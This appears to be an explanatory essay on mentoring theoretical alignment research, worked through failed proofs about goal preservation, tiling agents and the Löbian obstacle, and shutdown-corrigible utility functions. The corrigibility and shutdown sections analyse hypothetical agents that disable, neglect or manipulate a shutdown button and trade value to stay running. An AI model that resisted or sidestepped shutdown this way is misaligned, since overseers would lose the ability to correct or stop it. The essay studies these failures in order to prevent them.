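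Xu and Wentworth disagree a little about examples. Wentworth's facilitator keeps asking for physical ones, while Xu warns that real-world examples have complicated structure that people then leave out. Xu would replace "pictures of animals, some of which are dogs" with 1,000-bit strings drawn from a specified distribution, and call a string a dog if its first 50 bits are all 1. Both seem right at different times, because physical examples help the speaker hold on to an intuition while the pair look for a claim, and bit strings are better for finding out whether the claim is true.

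### A constructed session: does an agent keep its goal?

In the invented session below, a mentee wants to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility never changes its goal. She argues that if an agent that wants paperclips came to want staples, it would go on to make staples, which is bad by the standard of its present goal, so it won't make the change.

The mentor asks for a concrete story. The agent is a machine with enough wire for 5 paperclips or 5 staples, and it has a button that changes its goal from paperclips to staples. Its utility is the number of paperclips it ends up with. It makes 5 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and none if it presses it.

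The mentee writes E(g, a) for the expected number of paperclips if the agent has goal g and takes action a. The goal is p for paperclips or s for staples. Call the action the agent will choose aₚ if it keeps its goal and aₛ if it switches. She wants to show that keeping the goal is at least as good:

E(p, aₚ) ≥ E(s, aₛ).

An agent that wants paperclips picks the action with the most expected paperclips, so she knows that

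E(p, aₚ) ≥ E(p, aₛ).

To finish, it would be enough to show that

E(p, aₛ) ≥ E(s, aₛ),

and there she is stuck. She is sure that the two sides are equal, but nothing she has written says so.

The mentor asks where the goal appears in the stuck line. It appears once on each side and is the only difference between the sides, because the action is aₛ on both. So the mentor borrows a question from the wiggling step and asks whether, if the machine does exactly the same things, the number of paperclips can change just because its goal is different. The mentee says no, since a goal affects the number only through what it makes the machine do, but the mentor still asks for an anti-example.

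After a while she thinks of a neighbour who likes staples and can read the machine's settings. As soon as the machine wants staples, the neighbour is so pleased that he hands over 8 paperclips he has no use for. The number of paperclips now depends on both the goal and the action:

| | Makes paperclips | Makes staples |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips | 5 | 0 |
| Wants staples | 13 | 8 |

A machine that keeps its goal makes paperclips and ends up with 5, while one that switches makes staples and ends up with 8. The machine should therefore press the button by the standard of its present goal. The conjecture is false, and so is the line where the mentee is stuck, because it requires 0 ≥ 8.

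The mentee first tries to repair the proof by assuming that nobody gives the machine paperclips. The mentor asks which line of the proof mentions gifts, and none does. The repair also fails in other cases. Suppose the machine already owns 10 paperclips and an inspector takes 8 from any machine that still wants paperclips. The machine ends up with 10 − 8 + 5 = 7 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches, so switching leaves it with more even without a gift.

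What the stuck line needs is that outcomes depend on the goal only through the actions it causes. This is the hidden lemma, and in symbols it says that the probability of an outcome o satisfies

P(o | g, a) = P(o | a).

It excludes both the neighbour and the inspector, and the mentee can point to the line that uses it. If she had started with the usual formula for expected utility, which contains only P(o | a), the proof would have worked immediately, because the formula's notation already assumes the lemma. Neither of them would have had a reason to think about neighbours.

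The mentor then changes the story slightly. Suppose the neighbour can't read the settings and gives 8 paperclips to any machine that makes staples. The hidden lemma now holds. A machine that wants paperclips makes staples to get the 8 paperclips, and a machine that switches also ends up with 8. Because the two options tie, a maximiser could press the button, so the word "never" is too strong even with the lemma.

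The repaired theorem is as follows. Suppose that an agent would have the same actions available under either goal, that if it keeps its present goal it will choose the action that is best by that goal, and that outcomes depend on the goal only through the action. Then the agent cannot increase its expected utility, by the standard of its present goal, by changing that goal. The proof takes one line:

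E(p, aₚ) ≥ E(p, aₛ) = E(s, aₛ).

If the agent also keeps its goal when there is a tie, it never changes its goal. The proof doesn't use the fact that aₛ is good for making staples, so the theorem covers a switch to any other goal. For an agent that acts many times, an "action" can be a complete plan for what to do in every situation, as long as the agent judges both plans by its present beliefs.

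The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the neighbour who reads the settings gives only 3 paperclips, the lemma still fails, but keeping the goal yields 5 paperclips and switching yields 3. The gift of 3 is therefore only a local counterexample, while the gift of 8 is a global one. In general, switching is better when the direct benefit of having the new goal is greater than the loss from acting on it.

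The new theorem's value depends on how often other people respond to an agent's goal itself, which might be quite often with AI systems. A developer who inspects a system and switches it off if it has the wrong goal is in the same position as the neighbour, so the theorem doesn't apply to that system. The work is still useful because it gave the mentee another assumption to keep track of. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *Abram Demski*, the outline of his MATS research stream, that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Nobody can prove safety without assumptions, so researchers have to keep track of the ones they make and connect them rigorously.

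### When to give the answer away

The mentor in this session probably saw the hidden lemma as soon as the stuck line appeared, and could have named it in ten seconds. But Wentworth's rules forbid facilitators from suggesting strategies, solutions or problems with the idea, because a vague idea is easy to replace by accident. If the partner starts to describe something and the facilitator says it sounds just like a well-known theorem, they will end up discussing the theorem. The partner had reasons to expect the original idea to be useful, perhaps reasons they couldn't put into words, and those may not apply to the theorem. The facilitator should write the theorem down and bring it up later.

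As a mentor, Wentworth is less strict. When asked how he teaches people one to one, he said mentees have to learn to recognise dead ends without relying on the mentor, but the mentor also has to make sure they don't stay stuck too long. People who work alone can find most of their own mistakes, but it may take them far longer.

These two pieces of advice suit different kinds of stuck point, so they conflict less than they seem to. While an idea exists only in the mentee's head, a confident suggestion from the mentor can make the mentee lose it. Once the claim is on paper, the mentor can examine it as well as the mentee can. If the mentee lacks only a standard inequality, the mentor may as well name it, because there is no private idea to lose.

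The paperclip session falls in between. The mentee had written down her claim, but only she knew whether her idea of a goal allowed for others seeing it. Even the question about holding the action fixed steered her a little, since the mentor chose what to vary. When a partner is stuck, Wentworth suggests a compromise, which is to offer the missing piece as a guess about what they mean, but only rarely. The mentor could have said, "It sounds like you're assuming that nobody can see the goal. Does that match what you had in mind?"

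Guessing at a mentee's idea works if the mentee can reject a wrong guess. Wentworth points out that a wrong guess can be very useful when people understand their idea well, because they can explain exactly what is wrong with it. People who understand theirs less well tend to adopt the guess. They also get stuck most often, and a junior researcher may be reluctant to contradict a mentor. Asking for an example before offering a guess is safer, because the mentor can then compare the two.

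Readers of Wentworth's advice raised two practical problems. One said that the pair should agree beforehand on what kind of conversation they are having, because someone who wanted suggestions will be disappointed to get only questions. Another enjoys building on other people's thoughts and feels slow and sidelined when holding back, and the questions this reader then asks tend to miss the problem. A mentor who is bad at waiting might do better to say what they think and label it as a guess.

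None of these researchers has measured how long is too long to stay stuck. Xu's limit of about three days applies to an experienced theorist's own work. The meeting schedule often determines how long a mentee waits for help. An earlier version of MATS's *Abram Demski* lists a two-hour group meeting in addition to the usual weekly hour alone with the mentor. If both meetings fell on the same day, a fellow who got stuck the next morning could wait six days for help. Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, planned weekly video calls but also offered to answer written messages throughout.

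Mentors also steer by choosing the problem, though practice varies a good deal. Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn, wanted participants to pick from a list. In a typical project, a participant would take an existing idea, explain it more rigorously than anyone had so far, and perhaps prove some basic results about it. The projects were for people who had already proved original theorems, not for beginners. The programme didn't run that year for lack of funding, but Kosoy offered similar projects through another fellowship in 2026.

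Other mentors leave more open. George Robinson, who supervises a theory stream described in MATS's *George Robinson*, prefers fellows who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. They try several problems and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week. Demski aims to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week. AFFINE's month-long alignment seminar near Prague in spring 2026, where Demski was a mentor, departed further from the usual arrangement. It relied on participants tutoring each other, and AFFINE describes the focus as finding frames, or ways to look at a problem, before trying to solve it.

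No one has compared the results of these programmes, so the best evidence is what mentors regret. Altair traces the trouble with four projects to letting the fellows choose whatever interested them most, and now thinks some of them would have been just as happy with a different project. Wentworth also regretted giving his apprentice too much freedom over which problem to work on. A mentor can limit that choice and still interfere very little with how the mentee thinks about the problem. A mentor who knows the problem well is also more likely to recognise what is missing when the mentee gets stuck.

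Once the missing piece has been identified, Wentworth recommends explaining the general pattern behind it, whoever found it. Without that explanation, the mentee with the paperclips could learn only to watch out for generous neighbours. The general pattern is that her proof replaced an agent with the actions it takes, which is safe only if nothing else in the world responds to what is inside the agent. She can check for that in her next proof without a mentor's help.

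## A failed proof about agents: trusting a successor

The theorem about the paperclip machine assumed that the agent knows what each version of itself would do. An AI system that rewrites its own code usually doesn't know this. If the new version is faster or smarter, the old one can't predict its choices, just as a chess player can't predict the moves of a better player. The old version has to decide whether to trust the new one based on a general description of how it reasons.

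In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to prove that a very cautious agent could approve such a successor. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents that in turn approve similar ones, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The proof got stuck at a step that almost anyone would accept, and they called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They refined the work at two workshops with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, according to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013).

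### The attempted proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent of this kind. One part, the suggester, looks for promising actions. The agent doesn't have to trust the suggester, because each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action, such as doing nothing. The proof must be written in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check every step. If the proof is missing or wrong, the agent takes the default action.

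Call an action safe if it is at least as good as the default. Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse and wants to hand over to a faster machine with the same checker and the same theory T. It needs a proof in T that handing over is safe:

1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only if it has a proof in T that b is safe. Otherwise it takes the default.
2. The default is safe.
3. So if the successor takes some other action b, T proves "b is safe".
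4. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. **(stuck)**
5. So every action the successor takes is safe.
6. So handing over is safe, provided that a successor that only ever took the default would be no worse than no successor.

Lines 1 and 3 come from reading the successor's code, and line 2 is true by definition. Nothing in T supplies line 4.

If the agent had a proof that opening a window is safe, it could check the steps and conclude that opening it is safe. But line 4 covers proofs that nobody has found yet, about actions that nobody has thought of.

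Write □φ for "T proves φ". Line 4 is one case of

□φ → φ,

and an agent that wants to rely on all of its successor's conclusions needs this for every sentence φ.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a theory can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves",

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

This holds for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check.

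One short proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then adding "φ is false" to T gives a consistent theory, U. U proves both □φ → φ and that φ is false, so it proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction, so U is consistent. U therefore proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

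If T proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove all the instances of □φ → φ that the agent needs.

Requiring line 4 only when φ is about the safety of an action doesn't help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. Let b be "open every window during a frost". If T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", then T proves that b is safe. The same is true of every other action, so the checker would approve anything.

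The student who got stuck at x ≥ 1 could assume that line and get a narrower but correct theorem, but the agent's theory would become useless if it contained the line missing from this proof.

### The button that nobody presses

Logicians can still construct a theory that has line 4, stated about the theory itself, as an axiom. The theory is inconsistent, but that may sound like a technicality, so Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the decisions the theory would justify.

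An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons like this every time and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

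An agent without the axiom can't justify waiting, so it takes its default action and presses the button. The gap that prevents the greenhouse machine from handing over therefore also prevents endless delay, and a good repair has to allow the handover without allowing the delay.

The obstacle also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on as before. The machine can't prove that its own proof checker, or an identical copy's, is consistent. An inconsistent checker could accept a bad proof that happens to recommend the best possible plan, so the machine can't rule out that carrying on would lead it to that plan. It therefore can't prove that any new plan is strictly better than carrying on.

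### A limited supply of trust

The first repair gives the successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every φ. Let T₂ be T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each theory has such axioms only about the theories below it. Assuming slightly more than ZFC, logicians can show that all of these theories are consistent.

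An agent that uses T₇ can now prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't approve even a copy of itself. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the one before, since T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent and T₆ can't.

The failure exposed an ambiguity in the phrase "trusting one's own reasoning". The designers trust T, so they accept that whatever the agent proves is true, and they justify building the agent on that basis. They make this argument from outside T, but the original proof assumed that the agent could make it inside T. In Lakatos's terms, line 4 is a hidden lemma, but an unusual one, because it may well be true of T even though T cannot prove it.

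A junior theorist would probably think line 4 is trivial, since a proof is supposed to show that a claim is true, and might spend a week looking for the missing technique or simply write the line down and move on. A mentor should ask whether the theorist or the agent is asserting the line. If it is the agent, the mentor should then ask what happens when φ is "0 = 1". After that, the mentor could ask whether the proof really needs the agent to trust its successor about every sentence, with certainty, and for all time. Each of the later repairs gives up one of these three requirements.

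### Repairs that keep the proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own way around the shrinking theories was parametric polymorphism, a name borrowed from programming for code that works in the same way whatever type of data it gets. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some whole number, but no axiom says which. In outline, the theory can say about itself that

if T proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1).

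This is weaker than line 4 because the conclusion is about a smaller number. It is also sound, whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. If everything T proves is true when κ is 5, then the axiom is true when κ is 6, and likewise for every other number.

Suppose the greenhouse machine acts only on a proof that the temperature will stay in range for the next κ steps. Its successor will act on proofs of the same claim, starting one step later. The axiom lets the machine conclude that the temperature will stay in range for κ − 1 steps after the handover. It checks the present step itself, which makes κ steps in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the machine can approve a successor with the same theory, and that successor can approve another.

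The repair works only if the goal comes in steps. Someone outside the theory can see that the guarantee holds for every number of steps, but the agent can't prove even that κ is greater than 0, because doing so would prove its own consistency.

Another repair, by Benja Fallenstein, uses an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the *next* one, so there is always another theory to trust. Fallenstein and Soares explain that this is possible because the trust covers only claims of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each time separately. For example, it covers "the greenhouse never overheats", because one bad reading would refute that claim. It doesn't cover "someone will eventually press the button", which no amount of waiting would refute, so the agent can't use this kind of trust to put off pressing the button. They also show how to put a comparison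 of expected utilities into the required form, if the utilities are computable and later ones count for less.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a post by James Payor, returns to a toy version of the problem in which a program accepts successors that are provably safe. The program fails to prove itself safe, but a small change to the setup restores its self-trust.

### Repairs that use probabilities

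In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz tried to replace proof with probability. Their system assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. It can't have exact access to those probabilities, because of sentences such as "the probability assigned to this sentence is below 0.5". With exact access, if the system assigned this sentence 0.4, the sentence would be certainly true and its probability would have to be 1. If the system assigned it 0.6, the sentence would be certainly false and its probability would have to be 0. The system avoids the contradiction by assigning the sentence exactly 0.5 and having only approximate access to that number. It is certain that the number lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, or within any narrower margin, but assigns probability 0.5 to its being below 0.5.

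This condition, that an agent knows its own beliefs only to within an arbitrarily small error, is usually called probabilistic reflection. It avoids the obstacle with what seemed a small concession, but no computer could implement the system, and Fallenstein found in 2014 that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based agents do.

MIRI researchers next developed reflective oracles, which let an agent that reasons with probabilities have hypotheses about agents like itself. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, objects that these oracles can look ahead to the output of any computation, including the agent's own. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already ruled this out with their Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires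 an account of trust to work even if the agent can't predict its successor's choices.

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, come closer. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before it has had time to prove or refute them. It works like a betting market whose prices are the probabilities, and in which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition replaces the older standard that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose them money. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that the older standard assumes a bookmaker who knows no more than the person betting, and with limited computing time it isn't clear what either of them "knows".

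Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.9, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. Trusting later beliefs is different from trusting later decisions. By late 2024, Sam Eisenstat had a tiling result for decisions based on logical induction, though *Seeking Collaborators* describes the result as limited.

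### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust differently. One agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. This definition is relative to a list of possible modifications and doesn't involve proofs. An agent tiles if its earlier self trusts its later self in this sense.

Many ordinary decision procedures fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will keep its $10, so its earlier self would want to modify it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent always do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

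The easiest theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, at once. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. The neighbour who rewards the paperclip machine for its settings is unfair in this sense. The three authors find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

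They then consider a version that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is wiped in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice will be red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it chooses red. An agent like this would have a good reason to modify itself.

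Demski and colleagues could rule such cases out by assuming that the agent's individual choices already fit together well. But they call this a bold and unjustifiable assumption, since the agent then trusts its decisions because the theorem assumes it thinks they are good. It is uncomfortably close to repairing a proof with "if P, then Q". Their third theorem uses five narrower assumptions instead:

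| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and can't force further self-modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to force it and giving that response anyway |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best later response, judged alone, is also best when judged together with its present action |
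| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by this procedure, but need not know what it will choose |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from whatever later response comes out best as from the best pair of actions it can name |

In the proof, fairness implies that a self-modifying action is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a specific response later. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the agent replace that specific response with "whatever comes out best" without losing value. The other assumptions imply that the agent would have chosen this anyway, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

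The result satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't know its later choice. But the agent must either know or overestimate how good that choice will be. The authors compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move, and admit that it almost violates the principle. They suspect that researchers can relax the limits on self-modification considerably but not completely, since an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

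Later work has addressed these assumptions one at a time. The 2025 theorem treats self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work. In a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its reasoning. Demski (2026) calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. The follow-up grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of the agent might communicate. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski recalls a strong early sense that some sort of proof should work, long before he seriously tried to write one.

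*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* challenges the fifth assumption. It offers a choice between limited optimality, with a condition the agent can check for itself, and the best overall policy, which requires the agent to explore its environment.

### Whether the obstacle is about agents at all

Löb's theorem is about provability, and Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that it fails for probabilities. Everyday trust suggests why. A person can trust tomorrow's weather forecast without believing today that it will rain. Löb's theorem rules out the equivalent for a formal theory, because if the theory proves "if this theory proves that it will rain, then it will rain", it also proves that it will rain. People don't need that kind of trust to make everyday plans, and hardly any AI system chooses its actions by proving theorems about them.

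Demski has come to agree with much of this. In a discussion beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He thinks demanding a proof that every action is safe is a mistake. He would rather prove properties of the whole system, then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects similar reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents.

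Fallenstein and Soares anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, an AI system might use logic for its own source code even if it uses probabilities for everything else, because code is one of the few things it can prove anything about. High confidence matters if a system rewrites itself often. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, it has a 63% chance of ruining them within a million rewrites. Second, the story of the button doesn't involve formal proof, only an agent that trusts its later self enough. The 2013 probabilistic system failed in the same way.

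The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a system that can't be confident enough in a rewrite can make fewer rewrites. The second is harder to dismiss because it shows that too much self-trust is dangerous in more than one formalism, although it doesn't show that every agent faces a version of Löb's theorem.

When researchers restate the problem with probabilities instead of proofs, the contradiction disappears, so the strict form of the obstacle is specific to agents that act on proofs. But the proof in *Understanding Trust* still has to assume that the agent's later choices will turn out well, and this assumption, called Faith in Joint Argmax, replaces line 4. This is progress, because a strong assumption that might be true is much better than one that makes the theory inconsistent. The proof doesn't settle when a realistic agent would be right to make the new assumption.

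## A failed proof about goals: an agent that accepts being shut down

An agent that trusts its successors may still have the wrong goal, and then its developers will want to switch it off. The agent normally has a reason to stop them, since it can't do much for its goal while off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would remove this reason. They call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction".

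They first describe corrigibility informally. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them do so. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety equipment, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. It stays correctable as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

They then narrow the problem to an agent with one shutdown button, and list five requirements for its utility function:

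1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the programmers' first attempt at a normal goal.

Repairing a broken button is in the informal description but not in this list, although the fourth requirement comes close.

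### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers press the button half the time. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Disabling it is worth 10, so the agent disables it.

Making shutdown more attractive can easily go too far. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and making sure that someone presses it is worth 20. An agent that can't reach the button might then do something harmful to get the programmers to press it.

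Making shutdown worth exactly 10 solves the problem only until something changes. If the agent wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 50, it has a reason to disable the button again. Soares and colleagues therefore use a correction that keeps up with the agent's prospects, adapting a technique by Stuart Armstrong, who was one of the four authors. Write W for the utility of normal work, S for the utility of shutting down properly, and a for the agent's first action. The combined utility is

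U = W if nobody presses the button,

U = S + f(a) if somebody does,

where the correction is

f(a) = E(W | not pressed, a) − E(S | pressed, a).

In the example, f is 10 − 1 = 9. Adding 9 to the shutdown branch makes it worth 10, the same as normal work. The agent now gets 10 whether it disables the button or leaves it alone. In general, both branches have the same expected value, so

E(U | a) = E(W | not pressed, a).

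This technique is called utility indifference. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f(a) is fixed and the agent can only affect S. It also won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. If disabling the button uses up 0.1 utility, the agent gets 9.9 by disabling it and 10 by leaving it alone.

### The button breaks

Now suppose the button stops working, and repairing it would lose the agent 0.1 in work. If the agent ignores the fault, nobody can shut it down, and it gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9.9 when nobody presses it and 1 + 8.9 = 9.9 when somebody does, so it leaves the button broken.

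A student who wanted to prove that the agent keeps its button working would need

E(U | repair) ≥ E(U | ignore).

By the formula for E(U | a), this is the same as

E(W | not pressed, repair) ≥ E(W | not pressed, ignore),

and there the student is stuck, because in the example it says 9.9 ≥ 10. A mentor should notice that S has disappeared from the line. Nothing about shutdown can affect the agent's choice, because the correction cancels it out. The student can't simply undo the cancellation, which is also what stops the agent from disabling the button.

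The proof of indifference is correct, but "accepting" shutdown was ambiguous. It can mean that the agent doesn't mind whether anyone presses the button, or that it wants its programmers to be able to press it. The two kinds of agent look the same until the button needs maintenance, which only the second has a reason to do. The phrase "tolerates or assists" covers both meanings, but utility indifference achieves only the first.

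Soares and colleagues found this failure themselves and proved a more alarming version of it. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Software that stops the machines on a shutdown signal allows work worth 9.9. Software that ignores the signal allows work worth 10, but S drops to −1,000 because the machines carry on with nobody in charge. The correction is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the shutdown branch back up to 10. The agent would therefore choose the second program however low S was.

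The second and third requirements also fail, though less obviously. Suppose that work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value is 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E(W | not pressed) would be 10. The correction would make the tails branch worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Their proof rules out sacrificing expected work, as the formula measures it, to change the chance of a press. The arm increases expected work by that measure, so the proof doesn't cover it.

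One way to fix the theorem is lemma-incorporation, which turns the broken step into a condition. Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* (2023) that utility indifference can ensure a weak form of obedience under several conditions. Among them are that the person stays vigilant and can still shut down everything, including subagents, and that caution doesn't lower the agent's utility. The theorem is useful, but it doesn't cover the case where the repair lowers the agent's utility by 0.1.

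The alternative is to decide how much a working button is worth. Soares and colleagues noticed that their fourth and fifth requirements are in tension, because an agent that spends effort on staying correctable is no longer simply maximising W. Telling it to put staying correctable above everything else would be no better, since it might use up valuable resources checking the button repeatedly.

Two papers from 2025 try to meet every requirement on the list. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) can be applied to any goal and meets all the requirements except the fourth, which an extension addresses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates safety from performance and gives safety priority. Such an agent should be willing to accept a loss of 0.1 for a repair, but its designers still have to specify when it has checked the button often enough.

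### Thornley's three theorems

Perhaps utility indifference was just an unlucky choice of formula. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks a more general question, which is what assumptions about an agent are enough to cause trouble with the button. The first of his three theorems concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It has six premises:

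| Premise | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what happens otherwise |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects that the agent rates equally makes no difference to it |
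| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | The agent wants a higher probability of whatever it prefers |

These imply that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause a press. The proof treats each action as a gamble between "pressed" and "unpressed". Tampering changes only the odds, so the agent picks the action most likely to produce the outcome it prefers.

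This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that such cases are rare if the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Suppose an agent always prefers discovering more facts to fewer, provided that it stays on for the same length of time. It might rate a short run with four facts equal to a long run with three. But then it must prefer a short run with five facts to that long run, so each long run can tie with at most one short run. If each run can have zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. At most six of these are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

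The third theorem covers cases where an agent has to give up a lot to tamper. A reasonably patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose it also thinks that a day on which it discovers nothing is no better or worse than being off. Then it would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and be shut down. It will give up 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient agent will give up more. This is awkward because an agent's usefulness depends largely on its patience.

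An agent that doesn't tamper must violate at least one premise of each theorem that would otherwise apply, so Thornley looks for a premise that developers could safely remove. Without Backward Induction the agent can't plan even one step ahead, and without Better Chances it can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Utility indifference gives up Option Set Independence and has the problems already described. Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering, but they couldn't be confident that the dislike was strong enough or that it extended beyond the methods they had trained the agent to avoid. Completeness is the most promising candidate left.

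### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Someone who can't decide between two very different jobs usually still can't decide if one employer offers an extra $100 a year. If they had rated the jobs exactly equal, the $100 would have settled it. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap, and an agent with complete preferences has none.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two runs of different lengths. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent can still prefer one run to another of the same length. This proposal blocks the second theorem, because an agent with no preference between a short run with four facts and a long run with three needn't prefer a short run with five to the long one.

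A paperclip-making agent shows how this affects its behaviour. It can allow shutdown, or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Whether the run is short or long, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting. It has no preference between short and long runs that could make up for the paperclip lost by resisting, so it allows shutdown.

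The proof also needs the principle that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. Thornley's example is a prize wheel at an ice cream shop. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't slip the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. He calls this behaviour neutrality. Neutral agents don't resist shutdown as long as resisting means giving something up, and it almost always takes at least a little time or energy.

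A neutral agent also won't repair a broken shutdown button if the repair means making one fewer paperclip and only makes an early shutdown more likely, unless its developers have trained it to value repairs. Thornley acknowledges that his definition of a shutdownable agent is narrower than corrigibility and doesn't include repairing the button.

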